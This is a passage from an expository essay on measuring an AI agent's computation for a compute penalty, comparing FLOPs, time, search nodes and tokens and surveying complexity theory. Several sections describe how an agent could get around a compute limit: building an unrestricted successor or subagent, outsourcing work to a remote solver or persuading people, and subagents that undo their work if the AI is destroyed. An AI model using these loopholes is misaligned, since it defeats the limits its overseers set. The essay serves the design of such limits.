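| Every process started under the planner's authority | 1.001 × 10¹⁸ | 1.001 × 10¹⁸ |
| Computation that would not have happened without the planner | 1.001 × 10¹⁸ if the solver would have been idle | 1.001 × 10¹⁸ if the rented machine would have been idle |
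| Everything that influenced the planner's action | Over 10¹⁸, and over 10²¹ with training | 10¹⁵ plus all earlier influences, but none of the copy's work |

Computation is easiest to measure within a physical region. But this leaves out the solver and includes anything else that runs there, such as the company's payroll software if it shares the chip.

Counting by authority includes the solver's computation because the planner requested it. Existing records could support this rule, since operating systems log which program started which, and cloud companies bill customers for the computing they order. The rule fails when the planner gets work done without a recorded request, for example by persuading an employee at the depot to run a search.

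Counting the computation that would not have happened without the planner needs no such records, but it requires a guess about what would have happened instead. If the solver would otherwise have spent the same time on another customer's problem, the planner's call adds nothing, and the count falls to 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The rule can also attribute to the planner work that it neither requested nor used. If its vans change the traffic and 100 rival planners each run one more time in response, those runs add 10¹⁷ FLOPs to its count.

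Counting everything that influenced an agent's decision has no natural stopping point. For a planner that uses maps, the count includes the planner's training, the work of the people who made the maps, and whatever influenced those people. Yet it leaves out everything a copy of the planner does after the decision, because later computation can't influence an earlier choice. A measure of effort that covers only the computation behind a decision will therefore undercount the effort of an agent that quickly decides to build a successor and leaves the thinking to it.

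### Successors and human thinking

Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) describes this loophole. An AI that must achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles could create a subagent that has the same goal but no such limit. Counting the subagent's cycles too, which is the obvious response, requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong asks whether the definition should cover a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or an idea that spreads through the population and changes what people do. A pile of rocks with water running through it could also be a slow computer.

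In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tries to identify subagents by the information they process. An AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. The AI is about to be put to sleep, and someone will announce the right door a few seconds later. It can program a simple robot to open a door at random, which succeeds 1% of the time, or to listen to the announcement first, which always succeeds. If a human guard tries to stop the robot, a robot with a powerful enough bomb needs to process very little to get past, while an unarmed robot has to negotiate with or trick the guard. Armstrong suggests rating robots on a scale from those that follow preset actions to one that the AI controls fully, but expects the idea to fail without further additions.

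The scale is also unreliable as a measure of effort. It measures how much the robot's processing improves the outcome, and a small amount of processing can improve it a great deal. To go from 1% to 100%, for example, the robot only has to recognise a number between 1 and 100, which takes very little computation.

A broad definition of a subagent again raises the problem from Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* of how to count the thinking of an agent's successors as the agent's computation without also counting all later human thinking. Counting all computation that would not have happened without the agent gives the wrong result for people. If the route planner saves a dispatcher an hour a day, and the dispatcher spends that hour learning chess, the dispatcher's thinking about chess counts as the planner's computation. The planner could then improve its score by making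 people think less. Exempting all human thought would avoid this, but the planner could then have a team of people search for routes without their thinking being counted.

Counting by authority gives a more sensible answer in both cases. The planner's total includes the team's computation, because the planner gave them the task, but not the chess. However, this works only if the overseer can recognise an instruction, and a capable agent might influence people without giving any. A successor could also start its own successors, so the total would have to include the whole chain for as long as any of them kept running.

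Armstrong considers an alternative that does not require deciding which computation belongs to the AI. Designers could limit how much the AI changes the world, directly or through subagents. The AI could still create subagents, but they could not have much influence. This needs a definition of influence, which may have its own loopholes. For example, if the rule is that the AI's influence must disappear if the AI stops, the AI could satisfy it by creating powerful subagents that act freely but would carefully undo their work if anyone destroyed the AI.

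## Counting operations, elapsed time, search nodes and tokens

Once designers have decided where the agent ends and its environment begins, they can measure the agent's computation. Engineers mostly measure it in floating-point operations, elapsed time, search nodes or tokens, which are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

### Floating-point operations

An engineer can estimate how many FLOPs a neural network needs without running it. Most of its parameters are weights. For each token, a weight multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the product to a running total, which makes one multiplication and one addition. A network with N parameters therefore uses about

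2N FLOPs per token

in a forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. The route planner has 10⁹ parameters, so it uses 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token. If it reads each candidate plan as 500 tokens, scoring one plan takes 10¹² FLOPs.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's error. Every layer then needs two more calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own corrections. These add 4N, so training on D tokens takes about

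6 × N × D FLOPs.

At this rate, the planner's 10²¹ training FLOPs correspond to about 170 billion tokens.

The 2N rule leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a term that grows with the square of the input's length. If the planner's network has 20 layers, each 2,000 numbers wide, attention adds about 1% to the total for a plan of 500 tokens and would double it for a plan of 50,000 tokens.

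Researchers also count FLOPs differently. Multiplying two lists of n numbers pair by pair and adding up the products takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 FLOPs. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (Asperti et al., 2021) notes that some researchers call this n FLOPs. The 2N rule and *SweetSpot* (2026) follow the more common convention of counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOPs. A cap of 10¹⁵ FLOPs would allow the planner 1,000 candidates under this convention, or 2,000 if the pair counted as one FLOP.

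A FLOP count does not include the work of moving data. To generate each new token, a language model must fetch its weights from memory, and the chip's arithmetic units may be idle for much of that time. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), chips that generate text run far below their advertised peak speed and use more energy on moving data than on arithmetic. An 8-bit multiplication also adds as much to the count as a 32-bit one.

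A count of FLOPs leaves out integer arithmetic, so it would miss most of the computation done by Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess players. The program works mostly in low-precision fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a standard test of processor speed.

An operation count based on a network's design can differ from the number of operations the chip performs. A program can reduce that number by skipping weights that equal zero. Training software often increases it by discarding intermediate results to save memory and recalculating them later.

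### Elapsed time

Elapsed time includes the waiting and data transfers that a FLOP count leaves out, but it depends on the machine. For example, Stockfish plays much better on some chips than on others when it has 0.05 seconds per move, so *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) limits how many moves ahead Stockfish looks rather than its time per move.

Time also depends on what else the machine is doing. Companies that run language models usually process requests from several users together, in a batch. For each new token, the chip reads the network's weights once for the whole batch, and also reads a separate record of the preceding text for each request. Aun and colleagues write the cost of one token for one request as

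W/n + K,

where W is the size of the weights, n is the number of requests in the batch and K is the size of one request's record. If W is 10 and K is 1, a token costs 11 units when a request runs alone and 2 units in a batch of ten.

Aun and colleagues use this formula to prove that no meter can satisfy three conditions at once:

- the charges for separate requests add up to the total charge
- the charge for a request does not depend on what else is running
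- the total charge always matches the resources used.

Suppose ten requests each need one token. They use 20 units of the chip's resources if processed in a single batch and 110 units if processed one at a time. A meter that satisfies the first two conditions gives the same total in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. If an agent's computation were instead measured by its share of the chip's resources, the same thinking would count as less computation when the machine was busy.

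Dividing the time by the number of requests doesn't give the time each one takes, either. If a chip finishes a batch of 100 in one second, it processes 100 requests per second, but each request still takes a full second.

More machines also shorten the elapsed time. Ten chips could each score 100 of the route planner's 1,000 candidates and finish in 1 second instead of 10, though not every computation can be divided this way.

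### Search nodes

A node is one position or plan that a search program examines. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured a chess program's computation in searches per move instead of seconds. Each search follows one line of play and usually ends with the program's neural network evaluating a new position. When the number of searches is fixed, a faster chip or other programs running on the machine can change how long a move takes, but not how much the program searches.

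Counting searches works well for comparing a program with itself. On the Elo scale, where stronger players have higher ratings, Braun's program reached about 2,450 with 100 searches per move and about 3,250 with 100,000. But it reached about 1,660 with no search, by playing the moves its network produced, so a count of zero does not mean the program did no computation.

Nodes are much less useful for comparing different programs. Braun ran 100-game matches between the program and Stockfish, with a limit on each side. The table gives the closest match at each limit, with draws counted as half a win. The last column is Stockfish's node count divided by the number of searches by Braun's program.

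| Searches per move, Braun's program | Nodes per move, Stockfish | Score of Braun's program | Stockfish nodes per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 2 |

The two programs were about equally strong in each of these matches, but one search was equivalent to 100 Stockfish nodes at the smallest limit and only 2 at the largest, so no fixed ratio would convert one count into the other.

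The computation behind a node varies even more. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero used a large neural network to evaluate each position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, has about 109 million parameters and treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. By the 2N rule, evaluating one position takes about 2 × 109 million × 64 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. Even if Stockfish needed a million integer operations per node, a Leela node would take 14,000 times as many operations.

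Nodes within the same program can differ too. In the computer-chess forum thread *TCEC Question*, Ernest and Ovyron (2020) discuss a definition of Leela's node rate that includes positions that take almost no computation because their evaluation is already in memory. SPEC warns that when Stockfish runs on several processor threads, the order of operations changes from run to run, so the program may search different positions and even choose a different move.

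### Tokens

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. A tokenizer, the part of the system that splits text into tokens, might treat a common word as one token and break a rare word into several. Tokenizers differ between models, and Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from 4 to 9 tokens. They also ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis.

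Differences in how much models write can matter more than differences between tokenizers. *OckBench* (2025) ran several tokenizers on the same model's answers, including its long written reasoning, and the counts differed by at most 10%. It attributes the much larger gaps between models in its tests to some models writing more than others. Users can't always see this writing. In *Switchcraft* (2026), GPT-5-nano averaged 272 tokens per answer, of which 206 were reasoning that the user paid for but never saw.

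Two models that produce the same number of tokens may do very different amounts of computation. By the 2N rule, generating a token takes a hundred times as many FLOPs in a network with 100 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. Aun and colleagues propose a common unit based on the cost of generating one token with a particular model on a particular chip, with a batch of 32 requests. In their simulations, charging the same rate for every token mispriced customers' usage by a factor of 7.4. Using their unit reduced this factor to 2.4, and a later correction for the actual batch size reduced it to 1.06.

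### Four counts for one decision

The table shows all four counts for one of the route planner's decisions, and how they change when an engineer alters one thing at a time.

| Change | FLOPs | Elapsed time | Nodes (candidates) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁵ | 10 seconds | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Ten chips instead of one | 10¹⁵ | 1 second | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Half as many bits per number | 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds | 1,000 | 500,000 |
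| Network ten times larger, a tenth of the candidates | 10¹⁵ | 10 seconds | 100 | 50,000 |
| Tokenizer that needs twice as many tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 20 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The times are correct only if the ten chips divide the work perfectly and each chip runs twice as fast with half the bits. Real gains are often smaller.

The larger network uses as many FLOPs to evaluate 100 candidates as the original uses for 1,000. Switching to the larger network with 100 candidates therefore cuts the planner's computation to a tenth if measured in nodes, but leaves it unchanged if measured in FLOPs. Neither count shows how strongly the planner optimizes, because the larger network may evaluate each plan more accurately but has fewer to choose from. With the less efficient tokenizer, the planner does twice the work to compare the same routes.

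### Disagreement between the counts

In tests of real networks, *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that the most efficient network often depends on the measure a researcher chooses. The paper compared versions of an image-recognition network that cuts each picture into squares and treats each square as a token. With squares 8 pixels wide, the network had 86.5 million parameters and used 78.5 billion FLOPs and 7.17 milliseconds per picture. With squares 64 pixels wide, it had 95.3 million parameters, or 10% more, but used only 0.93 billion FLOPs per picture, less than one-eightieth as many, and took 0.11 milliseconds.

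EfficientNets are a more worrying case for a compute penalty. Designers found this family of networks with an automated search for designs with few FLOPs. Dehghani and colleagues report that EfficientNets run more slowly than two other families with a similar number of FLOPs. The search reduced FLOPs without a matching gain in speed.

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated Asperti and colleagues' timing tests on a newer graphics chip, which ran them about ten times as fast as the original laptop chip. They tested layers that slide a small grid of weights across an image. In one series, they enlarged the grid and shrank the image to keep the number of FLOPs about the same. The layers generally took longer as the grid grew, because the chip can divide an image between its processors more easily than the grid, but at one point the time dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds.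 In another series, layers whose number of output channels was divisible by 4 ran 17% to 20% faster than the others, so adding a channel could make a layer faster despite the extra arithmetic.

The formula Asperti and colleagues proposed for predicting time from FLOPs usually underestimated the time on the newer chip. Barba Roque and Cruz could not tell whether the formula or their reconstruction of the method caused the errors, because Asperti and colleagues had not published all their code and settings.

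FLOPs track elapsed time more closely when the network and the machine stay the same. In *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025), the time taken by each of two language models rose with its FLOPs. An overseer could therefore use FLOPs to detect when the route planner is computing more than it did yesterday, but should be careful when using them to compare it with a planner of a different design.

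### The EU's rules for counting training

Regulators who use a FLOP count must decide in advance which operations to include. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do this for training under the EU's AI Act. The digital-policy project CADE explains the two main thresholds in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate text, audio, images or video. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs may fall into a stricter category for models that pose systemic risk.

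The European Commission gives developers two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and U the average fraction of that speed it achieves. The second uses the design of the network. For large language models of the standard kind, this is the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

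The route planner's training comes to 10²¹ FLOPs by either method, which is a hundredth of the lower threshold. For example, 100 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, running at half that speed for 100,000 seconds, perform 100 × 10⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 = 10²¹ FLOPs.

Developers must count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, and estimate the total to within 30%. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples with a model, keeps the best 10 and does not publish them, it must include the computation used to generate all 100.

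Other rules settle cases that a general definition would leave open to argument. Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, or the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. They may also leave out the training of a parent model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A developer could therefore use 10²⁴ FLOPs to train a parent and report only the much smaller number used to train the smaller model, plus the FLOPs used to generate any private training data with the parent.

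These rules make the count repeatable, and a 30% error matters little when the thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. It would matter more for a compute penalty, since 30% of the route planner's computation is enough to score 300 candidates. The rules count only training computation, so a model's count does not rise if it uses more computation for each decision.

### Agents that pay for each decision

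In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues tested a compute penalty on agents that play Atari video games. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The games run at 60 frames per second. The standard agent, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), looks at every fifth frame and chooses an action, so it makes 12 decisions per second throughout the game.

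The new agent, Compute DQN, chooses an action and whether to repeat it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, so it makes between 1.5 and 12 decisions per second. Each decision reduces its reward by an amount c, but repeating an action does not. For each game, the researchers set c to the ordinary DQN's average score per time step.

They measured computation in decisions because the number of decisions does not depend on hardware or software and closely follows the number of FLOPs. A decision includes all the computation the agent does to observe the game, choose an action, store the experience and learn from it. Each decision takes about the same amount of computation because the agent cannot change the size of its network.

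Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, in ten separate runs per game. Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions per second, less than a third of the standard rate, and scored higher on 75% of 46 games. Its largest gain was 487%, in *Amidar*, and its largest loss was 30%, in *Demon Attack*. The higher scores may have come from repeating actions rather than from the charge. Repeating actions let Compute DQN see more of each game for the same number of decisions, and earlier research suggests that repetition can itself help agents learn.

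There is better evidence that the penalty reduced thinking. In three games, the researchers varied it from a tenth of c to ten times c, and the agents made fewer decisions as it rose. They scored almost equally well in *Pong* at every penalty, but high penalties lowered their scores in *Breakout* and *Asterix*. The agents also learned when to think. In *Pong*, they usually made more decisions just before hitting the ball and fewer after it had left the paddle.

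The experiment shows that a penalty can teach an agent to save computation when it has no way around the penalty. These agents could not enlarge their networks or ask another program for help. If Orenstein and colleagues had let an agent choose its network while keeping the same penalty per decision, it could have made a few decisions that each used a lot of computation instead of many that each used little. They also did not test whether the agents became less likely to pursue extreme strategies.

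### Lower counts without less planning

The route planner could lower any of its four counts and still choose the best of the same 1,000 routes. If an engineer rewrote it to use integer arithmetic, its FLOPs would fall from 10¹⁵ to almost none. With ten chips, its elapsed time would fall from 10 seconds to 1. If the program gave the network ten routes at once and counted them as one node, the node count would fall from 1,000 to 100. A tokenizer that used one token for each common stretch of road might halve the number of tokens, which would save computation but leave the comparison between routes unchanged.

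A designer could block some of these changes by penalizing several counts at once. Extra chips don't reduce the number of FLOPs, for instance, and integer arithmetic doesn't reduce the number of nodes. But if the meters cover only the planner's own chip, none of the four counts includes the remote solver's work. They include only the planner's check of the returned plan, which takes 10¹² FLOPs, one node, 500 tokens and a hundredth of a second.

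## How the cost changes with the machine and the algorithm

The route planner's counts changed when an engineer replaced its chip or rewrote its program. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, treats these changes separately. One question is whether a computation takes about the same time and memory on a different kind of machine, and the other is whether a task requires a certain amount regardless of the algorithm. If a task does, an overseer could compare what an agent used with what the task required.

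### Changing the machine

In 1984 Slot and van Emde Boas proposed the invariance thesis, a standard for comparing machines. Accattoli and Dal Lago (2016) describe it in *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction Is Invariant, Indeed* as the claim that reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with a polynomial overhead in time and a constant-factor overhead in space (memory). If one reasonable machine solves a problem in T steps, another needs at most about some fixed power of T, such as T² or T³, and a fixed multiple of the memory.

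This is accurate enough for sorting problems into broad classes. The class P, which contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, is the same for every reasonable machine. Finer classes, such as the problems that a machine can solve in time proportional to n², depend on the machine (Forster, Kunze and Roth, *The Weak Call-by-Value 𝜆-Calculus Is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, 2020).

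Checking for palindromes, words like "level" that read the same in both directions, shows how much the thesis permits. A Turing machine with two tapes can copy a word of n letters onto its second tape, move one head back to the start, and compare letters as the two heads move in opposite directions. Each stage takes about n steps, for a total of 3n. A machine with one tape has to carry the letters from one end to the other. It erases the first letter, walks to the far end to compare it with the last, erases that one and walks back. Each walk is one letter shorter than the one before, so the total is about

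n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 ≈ n²/2.

A better program cannot avoid this growth. The head has a fixed number of internal states, so it carries only a few bits each time it crosses the middle of the tape. Suppose the middle third of a word of length n is the same letter repeated. To compare the outer thirds, the head must cross each of the n/3 middle cells a number of times proportional to n, so the comparison takes a number of steps proportional to n².

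For a word of a million letters, the two-tape machine takes 3 million steps and the one-tape machine takes 500 billion. In 10¹⁵ steps, the two-tape machine can process a word of about 3 × 10¹⁴ letters, but the one-tape machine can process only 45 million letters. Both machines count as reasonable. An increase in the route planner's operations from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ on another machine would also be consistent with the thesis, although one decision would then take about 300 million years at 10¹⁴ operations per second.

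The ratio between the steps a task takes on a one-tape machine and on a two-tape machine depends on the task and its size. Searching a word of n letters for a particular letter takes at most n steps on either machine, while checking whether the word is a palindrome takes n/6 times as many steps on one tape as on two. A designer therefore can't correct for the difference by multiplying the budget by a constant, and a budget in steps has a definite meaning only for a particular machine.

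### What one step should cost

Before comparing two machines, theorists have to decide what counts as a step. This was unclear for decades in the lambda calculus, a model of computation that has only expressions, with no tape or memory cells. A computation proceeds by beta steps, each of which applies a function to an argument by replacing every occurrence of the function's variable with the argument. For example, applying λx.xx to y gives yy. The number of beta steps is the obvious measure of time, but one step can copy an argument of any size.

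Accattoli and Dal Lago describe a family of expressions in which each step doubles the result of the previous one, so n steps produce 2ⁿ copies of a variable, and 50 steps produce about 10¹⁵. If each step counts as one unit, an agent that takes those 50 steps would do 50 units of computation, but a Turing machine would need at least 10¹⁵ steps to write down the output.

Accattoli and Dal Lago proved that the number of beta steps is a reasonable measure if the computation always carries out the leftmost, outermost substitution first. A machine can store a repeated expression once and point to it, copying it only when the copy allows a further beta step. The machine then produces a compact description of the output, instead of the output itself, in time polynomial in the number of beta steps and the size of the original expression.

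Counting Jean-Jacques Lévy's parallel steps is also natural, but it fails this test. Each step can perform many related substitutions at once. Some expressions need only a polynomial number of these steps, although the work of evaluating them grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. This count could therefore leave out almost all of an agent's computation.

Forster and colleagues settled the question of memory as well for a restricted version of the calculus, which evaluates an argument before passing it to a function. They measured space by the size of the largest expression that occurs during the computation. A Turing machine that carries out every substitution literally uses little extra memory but may take exponential time. One that uses pointers is fast enough, but the pointers can take up too much memory. Their machine begins with literal substitution and switches to pointers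 if the expression becomes so large that the pointers take little memory by comparison. The proof covers computations that end in a yes or no and use at least as much time and memory as reading the input requires.

Ordinary arithmetic raises the same problem. Accattoli and Dal Lago note that if an idealized computer can multiply numbers of any size in one step, the weight given to a step has to depend on the number of digits. Starting from 2 and squaring 50 times gives a number with about 10¹⁵ binary digits. A chip's floating-point numbers have a fixed number of bits, so counting every FLOP equally avoids this problem. But an agent that could design its own chip could lower its step count by making each step do more.

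### Blum's axioms

Manuel Blum wanted to study complexity without relying on any particular machine, according to *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. In 1967 he proposed two axioms for a measure of the resources a program uses. Let Φᵢ(n) be the amount program i uses on input n.

1. Φᵢ(n) has a value exactly when program i halts on input n.
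2. Some procedure can always determine, for any i, n and m, whether Φᵢ(n) = m.

Running time satisfies both axioms. To find out whether a program takes exactly m steps, we can run it for m steps and see whether it halts on the last one. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), also give examples of measures that fail. A measure that assigns zero to everything violates the first axiom, because it gives a value to programs that never halt. A measure that assigns zero to every run that halts, and no value to the rest, violates the second, because checking whether the cost is zero would mean determining whether an arbitrary program halts. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

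A count of FLOPs fails for the same reason. A program can do all its calculations in integer arithmetic. Its FLOP count is then zero if it halts, and no general procedure can determine whether it will. The second axiom therefore excludes measures that miss a whole kind of computation, as FLOPs miss Stockfish's integer arithmetic.

The axioms still admit some strange measures, such as the square of the running time. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that any two measures Φ and Ψ bound each other. There is a computable function r such that, for every program i and all but finitely many inputs n,

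Ψᵢ(n) ≤ r(n, Φᵢ(n)) and Φᵢ(n) ≤ r(n, Ψᵢ(n)).

A program with low complexity by one measure therefore can't have unboundedly high complexity by the other. Hartmanis and Hopcroft add that this means little in practice, since r can be arbitrarily large.

### Functions with no best program

Blum's speedup theorem applies to every measure that satisfies the axioms. For every computable function r, there is a computable function f such that, for every program i that computes f, there is another program j that computes f with

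Φᵢ(n) ≥ r(Φⱼ(n)) for all but finitely many n.

We can choose any speedup r first, and there will then be some f for which every program i can be sped up by r. If r(m) = 2ᵐ and program i takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large enough input, program j takes at most 1,000. Program j also computes f, so the theorem gives another program that takes at most the logarithm of j's time on large enough inputs. The same argument applies to each new program, so f has no fastest program.

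Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove the theorem by counting the tape cells that a Turing machine uses. Here is an outline of the proof for an increasing function r.

1. List all programs, and choose a function h that grows so fast that h(n) > r(h(n − 1)) for every n above 1.
2. To define f(n), look for the lowest-numbered program i below n that is still on the list and uses fewer than h(n − i) cells on input n. Let f(n) be that program's output plus one, and cross the program off the list. If there is no such program, let f(n) be zero.
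3. A program that computes f can never leave the list, because f differs from every program that does. Program i must therefore use at least h(n − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs. Otherwise its turn to be the lowest-numbered cheap program would eventually come.
4. A straightforward way to compute f is to simulate the programs on the list. The early ones can be the most expensive to simulate, because they have the largest allowances. But after some input v, every program among the first k that will ever leave the list has left it. A new program can store the values of f up to v in a table, ignore the first k programs from then on, and use at most h(n − k) cells.
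5. Let k = i + 1, and call the new program j. It uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells, while program i uses at least h(n − i), which is more than r(h(n − i − 1)).

Program j is faster because it stores more facts, not because its method is cleverer. Those facts are hard to find because working out v in general requires knowing which early programs will stay on the list forever. Van Emde Boas (1975) points out in *Ten Years of Speedup* that it is enough to store how many of the early programs will leave the list. The faster program is then one of a finite set, but no general method can identify it.

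Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the speedup theorem to compare an extremely fast computer with one that performs one operation every hundred years. If a function f has a large enough speedup, then for every program that computes f on the fast computer, some program computes f sooner on the slow one for all sufficiently large inputs.

### Why ordinary tasks may still have a cost

Computational Complexity's *Blum Complexity Measures* (2004) notes that the functions in Blum's theorem are usually large and artificial. Van Emde Boas knew of no interesting mathematical theory with this kind of speedup and thought it highly unlikely that one existed. He also reported the objection that a faster program is worthless in practice if its advantage begins only at inputs above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that many functions, unlike f, have programs that nobody can improve by more than a certain amount.

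Leonid Levin found a single method that is nearly optimal for every problem whose answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program p of |p| bits a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the time, and checks every answer. If p solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search takes at most

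2^|p| × t

steps, which is the program cost |p| + log t on a logarithmic scale. The factor 2^|p| does not grow with the size of the problem. Levin search is therefore within a constant factor of every program for the problem, even one that nobody has discovered. For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, that constant is about 10³⁰¹.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces most of this factor with the number 5 and does not need answers that are easy to check. The algorithm starts from any exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides its time between three processes:

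- One spends 10% of the time listing all mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program p solves the problem within a time tₚ.
- Another spends 10% working out these time limits for the input x.
- The third spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far, and regularly checks whether there is now a better one.

Hutter proves that the total time is at most

5 × tₚ(x) + dₚ × (time to compute tₚ(x)) + cₚ

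for every program p that has such a proof. The numbers dₚ and cₚ do not depend on x. Suppose someone discovered a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers, in about n² log n steps. Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of 5 of it for large enough matrices, as long as the method had a proof. This does not contradict Blum's theorem, because Hutter's algorithm ignores programs without a proof of correctness, however fast they are.

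The additive term cₚ is enormous because the algorithm goes through every shorter proof before it reaches the right one. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, while the route planner's chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year.

These results show that many tasks require an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the machine or algorithm, but only up to constants and as inputs grow without limit. An effort measure has to give a number for one decision of ordinary size, where the constants would outweigh everything else. In practice, the best available estimate of the computation a task needs is the amount used by the fastest known algorithm.

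### How the least known cost has fallen

The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Since 1969, better methods have been reducing the exponent. The exponents in the table come from *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The last column gives n raised to each exponent for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | n to this power, for n = 10,000 |
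|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Coppersmith and Winograd (1990) | 2.376 | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Alman and five colleagues (2024) | 2.371339 | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI (October 2026) | 2.25 | 10⁹ |

Constant factors can cancel these savings at practical sizes. Hutter wrote in 2002 that programmers did not use Strassen's method for this reason. But most of a neural network's FLOPs go to multiplying matrices, and the rule of 2N FLOPs per token assumes the standard method. If a faster method became practical, the route planner's chip could score the same plans with fewer FLOPs, but the rule would still give 10¹² FLOPs per plan.

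Gasarch, who wrote the post, thinks it is possible but unlikely that matrix multiplication has no smallest exponent. There might, for example, be a sequence of methods taking n^2.1 operations, then n^2.01, then n^2.001, and so on. Matrix multiplication would then be a natural task with no best algorithm.

The same post shows that intuition is a poor guide to where the improvements will stop. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that an algorithm could multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n operations. Harvey and van der Hoeven found such an algorithm in 2019, and the formula was simple enough that it seemed plausible no algorithm could do better. In 2026 OpenAI improved on it by a factor of (log n)^κ, where κ was 2^(−82). Other contributors have since raised κ to 2^(−14.38), which would save about 0.02% of the operations on numbers with a trillion bits, again ignoring constants.

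Theorists had based many of their estimates on the assumption that certain costs could not fall, including the costs of solving two problems called 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. In 3SUM, the task is to determine whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and a well-known algorithm takes about n² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, the task is to find the shortest distance between every two of n places in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier in which Gasarch shared this belief. The reasons were personal opinion and many people's failed attempts, though Gasarch did not count those failures as mathematical evidence.

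In October 2026 an internal model at the AI company Anthropic produced a proof that both problems have faster algorithms. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) rewrites and strengthens the proof, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm takes about 1% fewer steps for a million numbers, and it would halve the number of steps only for lists of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The improvement matters more to theory, because faster algorithms for 3SUM or shortest paths lead to faster algorithms for many related problems.

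Later that month, AI systems refuted a more important assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its given value. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

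As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm solves a formula with n variables and m conditions in time

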